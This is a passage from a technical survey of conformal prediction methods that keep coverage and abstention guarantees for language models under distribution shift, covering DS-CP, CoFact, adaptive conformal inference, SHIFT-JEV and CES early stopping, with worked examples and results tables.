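In an invented example, five calibration questions have the scores below, and there are as many new prompts as old ones. λ equals the largest weight, 1.5, so the weights and λ add up to 6.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability of "new" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
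| Weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accumulated mass | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Accumulated mass without weighting | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

For a coverage target of 60%, the unweighted threshold is 0.60 and the weighted threshold is 0.80. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.03 to the four options of a new question. The unweighted set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.40, which is only the first. The weighted set lowers that cutoff to 0.20 and contains the first three. If the new prompts had resembled the questions with low scores, with the weights in reverse order, the weighted threshold would have been 0.35 and the sets would have been smaller.

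For a target of 80%, the unweighted threshold would be 0.80, but the weighted one would be infinite, so every set would contain all the options. The fixed mass λ makes infinite thresholds less common. Under the original weighted method, a prompt that the classifier considered 90% likely to come from the new setting would have a weight of 9. This would put two thirds of the mass at infinity, and even a 60% target would produce the full set.

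Fixing λ gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap, provided λ is no smaller than the largest calibration weight. The gap is a weighted sum of total variation distances that compare the scores of calibration cases with the score of the new case. It is small if the heavily weighted calibration prompts have embeddings close to the new prompt's and if the scores behave similarly for nearby embeddings. An operator can't calculate the gap without answers from the new population.

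The paper also bounds the mass at infinity in terms of the effective sample size. At α = 0.1, these bounds imply that the threshold is always infinite when the effective sample size is below 9 and always finite when it is 81 or more.

In the later version of the paper, DS-CP becomes more cautious only when the calibration prompts have unequal weights, so it may not become more cautious after a complete change of subject. This version sets λ to the largest weight, so any factor common to all the weights cancels. If the classifier gives every old prompt the same tiny probability of being new, all the masses are equal and DS-CP is identical to the unweighted method. Lin and colleagues write that the method becomes more cautious when all the weights are low, a sign that the old data are hardly relevant, but that was true of the first version's default, λ = 1.

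Lin and colleagues tested 16 open language models on 17 MMLU subjects, with six options per question. They set the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With the unweighted method, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell below the target on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and made low coverage less common. It also made the prediction sets larger, an increase that Lin and colleagues call modest but show only in plots.

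Coverage rose most where it had been lowest and changed little where it was already adequate. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift instead of enlarging all sets alike. But a uniformly higher threshold could produce part of this pattern, because coverage of 97% has little room to rise. The unweighted method was the only main baseline. Running it at a stricter target, chosen to match DS-CP's average set size, would show how much the weights contribute.

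DS-CP needs a batch of unlabelled prompts and gives every prompt in the batch the same threshold, so it adapts to a new subject or group of users but not to an individual question.

### Filtering false claims in a changing stream

When users want a single answer, a filter can remove its doubtful claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) divides a response into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that at most a fraction α of filtered responses contain a false claim. The share of claims kept is the counterpart of set size for prediction sets.

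The paper warns that the guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar failure when the source of the claims changed. With a threshold set on claims written by GPT-4, the factuality of filtered responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B, could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to this filter for a stream of prompts that keeps changing, with no feedback afterwards on which claims were false. It runs several estimators of the weights in parallel, which learn from stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and combines them according to their past performance. It then computes a new threshold for each prompt, using that prompt's weight as the mass at infinity. The threshold is therefore specific to one input, although the weights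 depend on the stream so far.

The guarantee concerns the long-run average. After T prompts, with n calibration cases, the gap between the average rate of responses with false claims and α is at most of the order

max(T^(−2/3) V^(2/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2),

leaving out logarithmic factors. V adds up the changes in the input distribution from each prompt to the next. The result assumes covariate shift and bounded weights. It also assumes that the logarithm of the true weight is a linear function of the features that CoFact uses, which an operator has no means of confirming for text.

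Hu and colleagues describe the bound as approaching zero as T and n grow, but this happens only if the distribution changes more slowly over time. If it changes by the same amount v at every step, V is about vT and the first term stays at v^(2/3), however long the stream is.

CoFact did well in experiments even where the bound is weak. Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 steps, on medical answers (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData). One pattern switched at random between two distributions, so V grew in proportion to T. CoFact kept 90.0% of the medical responses and 89.7% of the biographies free of false claims, against a target of 90%. Rapid switching may be easy to handle in practice because, on average, it resembles one fixed mixture of the two distributions.

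The next table shows a gradual change from one distribution to the other. The group-wise filter comes from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), whose guarantee covers only covariate shifts in a class specified in advance.

| Data | Filter | Responses without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | Standard | 81.1% | 91.2% |
| MedLFQA | Group-wise | 94.0% | 38.9% |
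| MedLFQA | CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% |
| WikiData | Standard | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| WikiData | Group-wise | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| WikiData | CoFact | 89.6% | 74.8% |

The standard filter keeps the most claims on MedLFQA and the group-wise filter keeps the most on WikiData, but each misses the target by the widest margin there. The group-wise filter meets the target on MedLFQA by deleting over 60% of the claims. On WikiData, CoFact's factuality is only 1.2 points higher than the standard filter's, and its share of claims kept is 3.2 points lower. A slightly stricter target for the standard filter might have produced a similar result.

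Hu and colleagues also used real conversations in chronological order, calibrating on the first half and testing on the second. CoFact was below the target during the first 50 steps, before it had seen enough new prompts, and came close to the target after about step 150. The standard filter stayed below the target throughout.

### Recalibrating from the model's confidence

One can use the model's confidence on the new inputs to decide how much stricter the calibration must be, instead of reweighting the calibration cases. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*. They looked for an error level β at which a threshold calibrated on the old data gives 1 − α coverage on the new data.

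Suppose α is 0.1, and the classifier's highest probability is below 0.40 on 10% of the new images but only 4% of the old ones. The first estimate of β is then 0.04. If the highest probability is below 0.98 on 90% of the old images and 95% of the new ones, the second estimate is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The method takes the smaller estimate, 0.04, and calibrates on the old labelled images for 96% coverage instead of 90%.

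Yilmaz and Heckel state that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data. They prove that their first estimate works in a simplified model with two classes and two features, one of which is only loosely related to the class. For real images the evidence is experimental. The method greatly reduced the coverage gap on several variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and closed it in some cases.

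They also compared their method with weighted conformal prediction on six styles of image, using infographics as the new population. When the calibration data included all six styles, weighting closed the gap, while their method only reduced it. Their method did slightly better when the data contained only photographs, which fits weighting's need for old cases that resemble the new ones.

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, adjust the scores themselves. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible labels, which is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. Their first method is called ECP.

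1. Compute the entropy for every input in the new batch.
2. Find the value u that a share 1 − α of these entropies do not exceed.
3. Multiply every label's probability by u, or by 1 if u is smaller, and compare the result with the old cut-off.

In the calibration example at the start of the report, the cut-off was 0.18, so the set for a question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 had two options. If u is 1.3 for the new batch, the cut-off effectively falls to 0.18/1.3 ≈ 0.14, and the third option is included in the set. A more cautious version uses u² instead of u.

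The second method, EACP, also updates the classifier on each new batch, with a gradient step that reduces the entropy of its predictions. Unlike the updates to ORCA's probe, these carry over to later batches. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that both methods lose the statistical guarantee. Both methods need a batch of inputs because u describes the whole batch, and every input in it gets the same adjustment.

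No one seems to have adapted ECP, EACP or Yilmaz and Heckel's method to language models by late 2026. Correia and Louizos included ECP as a baseline in their 2025 work on optimal transport, with a fixed model and a single batch. ECP would need changes to work on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the entropy can't exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the basic version could lower the cut-off by at most 28%, and would leave it unchanged unless more than a tenth of the questions had an entropy above 1. With two options, the basic version would never change the cut-off, because the entropy can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

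A more basic problem is that all three methods rely on the model becoming less confident when it becomes less accurate. If a shift makes the model more confident but not more accurate, as a lower sampling temperature does, Yilmaz and Heckel's estimate of β rises above α, so the sets shrink when they should grow. ECP would also leave the sets too small.

### Set size and coverage together

The table shows results from Kasa and colleagues for a 90% coverage target, with the average set size in brackets. ECP and EACP are the versions with u². ImageNet-V2 is a new set of images collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, ImageNet-R contains artworks, and ImageNet-A contains images that are especially difficult for classifiers. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife camera traps, and RXRX1 contains microscope images of cells.

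| Test images | No adjustment | Model update only | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 62% (3.0) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 5% (3.6) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| iWildCam | 84% (3.9) | 84% (3.8) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| RXRX1 | 84% (81.8) | 87% (100) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |

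Without adjustment, the prediction sets average 3.4 labels on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but they contain the right label only half the time on ImageNet-R and 3% of the time on ImageNet-A. Someone who saw only the sets could not tell that they miss the right label so often.

Updating the model alone gives the smallest sets on ImageNet-R, at 3.0 labels. Coverage is also higher than with the unadjusted method, but the sets still miss the right label 38% of the time, so an operator who needs 90% coverage can't use them. On the same images, EACP's sets are smaller than ECP's and have higher coverage, so the model update clearly helps there, although coverage is still ten points short of 90%. On ImageNet-V2, where both methods reach 91% coverage, the update makes the sets larger.

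EACP's results also depend on the multiplier. On RXRX1, using u instead of u² gives 90% coverage with 133 labels per set, compared with 93% and 177 in the table. Kasa and colleagues found that more severe shifts need a higher power of u, but choosing the right power requires labelled data from the new population.

A calibration method that gives smaller prediction sets on familiar data can also lose more coverage when the data changes. Yilmaz and Heckel calibrated two methods for 90% coverage on ordinary photographs, then applied them to sketches of the same objects. The first method, used in the examples here, includes every label above a probability cut-off. The second adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. The first gives smaller sets, but its coverage fell to 38% on the sketches, compared with 64% for the second.

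Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret when coverage differs even slightly. Kasa and colleagues also tested a stream of photographs with gradually increasing corruption. EACP reached 88% coverage with sets averaging 22.4 labels. Several methods that learn the correct label after every prediction reached 90%, but their sets averaged at least 101 labels. Kasa and colleagues present this difference in size as a large advantage for EACP, but part of it may be due to EACP's slightly lower coverage. In its worst stretch of 128 images, EACP also missed the target by 20 points, compared with 5 to 7 points for those methods.

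## Adapting from feedback or from a single reasoning trace

In some applications, the operator learns after each prediction whether it was right. For example, the actual price appears the day after a forecast, or a user accepts or rejects an answer. The operator can use this feedback to keep adjusting a threshold, even without knowing how the inputs are changing. This approach suits deployed language models. As Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, exchangeability is difficult to justify for them because users adapt to earlier answers and operators update the models.

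### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal prediction set but change its error level after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the level used for the t-th set (a lower level produces larger sets), and err(t) is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The experiments used a step size γ of 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels nine hits.

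The next table applies the update to the earlier example with 19 calibration questions, whose two largest scores were 0.82 and 0.91. The sequence of hits and misses is invented.

| Question | Level α(t) | Score threshold | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.82 | Hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 0.82 | Hit | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 0.82 | Miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 0.91 | Miss | 0.0920 |
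| 5 | 0.0920 | 0.91 | Hit | 0.0925 |

After the first miss, the level drops below 0.1 and the threshold moves to the largest calibration score. The set for a question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 would now contain three options instead of two.

The long-run guarantee follows from the limits on α(t). Below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1, it returns an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that the error rate over T predictions differs from α by exactly (α(1) − α(T+1))/(Tγ), which gives

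|error rate − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ).

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.181 for T = 1,000 and 0.0181 for T = 10,000. It is this large because it also covers making too few errors, which can raise the level from 0.1 to as much as 1.005. Too many errors can lower the level only to −0.005, so the error rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 predictions and 10.2% after 10,000.

This holds for any model and any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary. But it only bounds the average error over the stream, so long runs of errors remain possible. Suppose the sets for 800 easy questions in a row all contain the right answer. The level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the sets shrink. If the next 100 questions are hard, all 100 sets could leave out the right answer while the level falls to 0.05. The error rate over the 900 questions would still be within the bound, at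 11.1%.

A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below 0, so the next set contains every option.

The method can follow real changes well. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four, which they chose because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive level kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90% on all four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

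In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) object that prediction sets can meet a long-run target without using any information about the data. With a 90% target, for example, a method could return every option on nine questions and an empty set on the tenth. Liang and colleagues instead add up, over all predictions, the distance between the target and the probability of coverage given the past. The example would score 9 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8 for every ten questions, while perfect calibration scores 0. Their method detects drift and discards outdated calibration cases. They prove that it is close to the best possible by this measure, but only for independent data points.

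The same kind of update could adjust a stopping threshold for a reasoning model, but each piece of feedback would require a full reasoning trace. A user's report of a wrong answer is not enough, because the full trace might have ended in the same answer.

### What weighting adds to the updates

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) combine these updates with reweighting of calibration cases and test what each part contributes. Before each answer, their method sets an upper limit on the answer's risk, where risk is, for example, 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct option. It counts an error if the actual risk exceeds the limit. To set the limit, it gives more weight to past prompts whose embeddings are similar to the new prompt's, and it relies on the most recent prompts when none are similar.

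They prove that the long-run bound holds for any weights, so average coverage can't show whether the weights help. They therefore measure errors in the first 150 steps after each abrupt change. The table gives averages over five kinds of simulated stream, with a target of 10%.

| Method | Errors after a change |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% |
| PromptShift-CRC without updates | 21.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% |
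| Updates with equal weights on recent prompts | 8.8% |
| DtACI (several step sizes in parallel) | 7.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the updates. DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, has the lowest error rate partly because its coverage is slightly above the target. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average risk limit, PromptShift-CRC was within 0.55 percentage points of equal weighting in every setting.

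Tests on real model outputs gave similar results. When GPT-2 continued toxic and harmless prompts, the error rate after a change was 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC and 9.3% with updates and equal weights over a long window. On MMLU, every online method met the target with a small Qwen model. But the model was wrong so often that the risk limit was above 0.5 on at least 99.9% of questions, and an operator who required human review above that level would have had to review almost every answer.

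Opoku and Banahene attribute the small effect of the weights partly to the embeddings, which group prompts by topic, because topic is only weakly related to risk. DS-CP also weights prompts by their embeddings, so the same weakness could limit it. The practical benefit of PromptShift-CRC is that users don't have to choose the length of the window of recent prompts. The shortest window worked best for the simulated streams and the longest for the GPT-2 outputs, and PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window.

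### Incomplete feedback

When a user picks the right answer from a list, the system learns that answer only if the list contains it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method picks the threshold for including answers at random from a fixed set, and gradually favours thresholds that have done well. If the list contains the right answer, the method can calculate how every threshold would have done, but otherwise it can infer only that all stricter thresholds would have missed the answer too.

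Yang and colleagues present a long-run coverage guarantee meant to hold even against an adversary who reacts to earlier predictions. But one term in their bound equals the excess error rate, so the bound limits errors only if that term shrinks over time. They support this with experiments in which the method did about as well as one that always sees the right answer.

Ratings of single answers carry less information. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that makes a language model answer "I don't know" when its confidence is below a threshold. ExAUL adjusts the threshold using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it can learn about many thresholds from one rating. For example, a thumbs-down on an answer with a confidence of 0.7 counts against every threshold up to 0.7, because each would have let that answer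 through.

Over T questions, ExAUL's expected number of errors above the target grows at most in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 questions is 100 excess errors. These would raise the error rate by two percentage points if the model answered 5,000 of the questions, but by 50 points if it answered only 200.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system never learns whether a prediction was right. On each question, the system can either return a prediction set or ask for the correct label. For example, a safety monitor might judge most prompts itself and pass a few to a person. The paper's method, OCPQ, requests labels for a random share, T^(−1/3), of T questions (4.6% for T = 10,000) and uses them to evaluate all its thresholds.

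OCPQ guarantees an expected coverage of at least β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3), where m is the number of thresholds, T is the number of questions, and β is a setting between 0 and 1. Raising β gives higher coverage but larger sets. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 questions, the guaranteed coverage is 22 percentage points below β. Even at β = 1, guaranteeing 90% coverage would take about 105,000 questions. The guarantee also requires that the questions not depend on the system's earlier behaviour.

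In experiments, coverage was well above the guaranteed minimum. Skalse and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort prompts into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk, then tested it on prompts rewritten to evade detection, which lowered its accuracy from 78.5% to 59.1%. At similar coverage, OCPQ's prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, even though OCPQ used about 5% of the labels and adaptive conformal inference used all of them.

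### Certified abstention and model updates

If labels arrive in batches, an operator can certify a new threshold for each new setting and also retrain the model. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does both for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route customer requests. A small classifier estimates the risk of each decision, and the model abstains if the risk is above a threshold certified with Learn-then-Test. Each known type of input has its own threshold. Unfamiliar inputs get a more cautious one, but the certificate does not cover them.

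Saeed and colleagues tested several abstention rules on nine shifted test sets, with three training runs of each model. The table shows how many of the 27 tests had an error rate above the 10% target and, in brackets, the average share of questions answered. The tests reuse the same questions across runs, so they are not independent.

| Abstention rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one threshold | 15 (43.4%) | 5 (55.5%) |
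| Learned score from uncertainty alone, one threshold | 5 (37.9%) | 3 (55.8%) |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 (33.3%) | 6 (60.1%) |
| SHIFT-JEV score, cautious threshold for all inputs | 3 (32.8%) | 2 (52.7%) |

Most of the improvement for the smaller model came from the learned score. Choosing a threshold by the type of input made almost no difference. Using the cautious threshold everywhere gave the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and treat it as unconfirmed.

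At a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, so its lack of failures at that target means little. The calibration sets were too small, as in the earlier examples with 50 calibration problems.

When a labelled batch from a new setting arrives, SHIFT-JEV trains the model on that batch and stored examples from earlier settings. It keeps the new version only if it does significantly better on held-out questions and loses at most five points on the earlier settings. It then uses separate cases to certify a threshold for the new setting.

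This retraining raised the smaller model's average accuracy to 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best of five other training methods. With the larger model, SHIFT-JEV reached 79.9%, while the other methods reached 80.3% to 81.2%. It had rejected an update that improved accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 held-out questions were too few to confirm the gain. Recertification on 160 cases was also unreliable. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered about 1% of the questions and got 40% of those wrong.

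The operator also has to notice when a new setting begins. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings almost never detected changes in how common each answer was. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's predictions with their usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of the complete changes, after about 36 questions.

### Betting on a single trace

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) presents CES, a method that collects evidence from the reasoning trace itself, without feedback or calibration data. After each step, CES prompts the model for a provisional answer and computes a signal between 0 and 1. The version that worked best uses stability, which is the number of identical answers in a row divided by eight and capped at 1, and smooths it over recent steps.

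An e-process treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler's wealth W starts at 1. Before each step, the gambler stakes a share κ of it, and the step then produces evidence v between −1 and 1:

W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + κ(t) v(t)).

The stake can depend only on earlier steps. CES increases it when past evidence was mostly positive and caps it at 0.5.

If the evidence does not tend to be positive, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/a is then at most a. For example, with a = 0.1, if a gambler who quits on reaching 10 got there more than 10% of the time, the expected final wealth would be more than 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is impossible with such bets. The limit applies to the whole trace, so CES can check the wealth after every step without correcting for repeated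 testing.

CES runs two such games on the same signal. In the commit stream, the evidence is the signal minus its slow-moving average, so wealth grows while the signal is above its recent level. In the abstain stream, the evidence is 1 if the signal has just fallen, −1 if it has risen and 0 if it is unchanged. If the commit stream reaches 1/a first, the model returns its current answer. If the abstain stream does, the model abstains and passes the question to a fallback. If neither stream reaches 1/a, the model finishes its reasoning.

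Suppose the provisional answer changes at every step until the model settles on one and repeats it. The paper's formulas then give these values for the commit stream.

| Repeats of the answer | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Slow average | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Stake | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wealth | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.50 | 5.44 | 11.45 |

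At a = 0.1, the model stops at the 14th repeat. At a = 0.01, the wealth has to reach 100, which takes 26 repeats.

The abstain stream can behave oddly because it does not depend on how far the signal falls. If the answer changes at every step from the start, the signal stays at its minimum, neither stream gains wealth, and the model uses its whole budget. If two successive answers happen to agree and the answer then changes at every step, the signal rises once and then falls slightly each time. The abstain wealth passes 10 at the ninth fall, although the model is about as far from an answer as in the first case.

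### CES against calibrated thresholds

Lee and colleagues compared CES with Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds on labelled problems. They tested three models on each of four mathematics benchmarks and gave Conformal Thinking 50 calibration problems in each of 40 random splits. The table shows the best accuracy with at most half the tokens of full reasoning, which has an accuracy of 0.726.

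| Method and signal | With abstention | Without abstention |
|---|---|---|
| CES, stability | 0.574 | 0.567 |
| Conformal Thinking, entropy of the answer | 0.441 | 0.545 |
| Conformal Thinking, stability | 0.415 | 0.538 |
| Conformal Thinking, confidence | 0.357 | 0.408 |

CES leads by 13 points with abstention but by only 2 points without it. Much of the 13-point gap comes from how Conformal Thinking abstained in this test. The variant that did best at half the tokens never exceeded 0.445 with abstention at any budget, but reached 0.683 without it. Conformal Thinking was also at a disadvantage because its safety margin is very large with only fifty calibration problems.

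The token counts seem to leave out the provisional answers, although Lee and colleagues describe them as included. CES matches the accuracy of full reasoning within the token budget of one ordinary trace, but requesting an answer at every step adds 45% to 85% to the tokens of a full trace. A separate comparison counts arithmetic operations, including those for the requests. With half the operations of a full trace, CES scored 0.478, still about four points ahead of both cutting every trace at the same share of its budget (0.435) and the best variant of Conformal Thinking (0.434).

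In the transfer test, Lee and colleagues set Conformal Thinking's threshold for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and applied it to the other models and benchmarks. At strict risk targets, 50 problems were often too few to certify any threshold. At looser targets, the transferred threshold was too cautious, so the models used more tokens than necessary. CES had nothing to transfer and achieved better accuracy for the same number of tokens throughout.

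CES also did well outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, with no more than 40% of the tokens, it averaged 0.528 over five models, compared with 0.465 for the best variant of Conformal Thinking and 0.447 for equal cutting. On a test of predicting the output of short programs, Conformal Thinking was ahead at 20% of the tokens (0.339 against 0.289), but CES was ahead at 40% and above.

CES needs no labels because its guarantee concerns the signal, not whether the answer is correct. Ville's inequality limits how often the commit stream stops a trace whose signal has no upward tendency. If a model settles on a wrong answer and repeats it 14 times, the signal rises and the commit stream stops the trace as it would for a right answer, which is not a false alarm under the theorem's definition.

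The measured error rates are correspondingly high. At a = 0.1, CES committed early to a wrong answer on 25.6% of all questions when full reasoning would have been right. The rate ranged from 16.0% to 40.8% across the 12 pairs. At a = 0.01, the average was still 13.5%. CES can use the same setting anywhere without recalibration, but the resulting risk varies.

Even the guarantee about the signal is weak in practice. The slow average lags behind the signal, so a gradual rise produces positive evidence and violates the theorem's assumption. Lee and colleagues give a second bound for this case by multiplying a by a constant measured on the data. For the commit stream, the constant was between 158 and 1,118, so at a = 0.1 the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step if an application needs a limit on wrong answers.

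### Needs, adaptation and guarantees

The table sets these methods beside ORCA.

| Method | What it needs in use | What it adapts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Whether each set contained the right answer | Error level of the next set | Long-run error rate close to α, for any sequence |
| PromptShift-CRC | Risk of each answer, revealed afterwards, and prompt embeddings | Error level and weights of past prompts | The same long-run bound, whatever the weights |
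| Yang and colleagues' method | The right answer whenever the set contains it | Choice among fixed thresholds | Long-run coverage, if one term of the bound shrinks |
| ExAUL | A rating of each answer given | Threshold for abstaining | Expected excess errors of order √T at most |
| OCPQ | Labels for a small random share of questions | Choice among fixed thresholds | Minimum expected coverage over a stream fixed in advance |
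| SHIFT-JEV | A labelled batch from each new setting | Model and abstention thresholds, between batches | Error rate among answers at most δ, with probability 1 − ε, in each certified setting |
| CES | Provisional answers during the trace | Accumulated evidence within the trace | Few stops when the signal has no tendency to rise; no limit on wrong answers |
| ORCA | Hidden states, and a threshold certified earlier on labelled problems | Probe weights within the trace | Error rate at most δ, with probability 1 − ε, for problems like those used in calibration |
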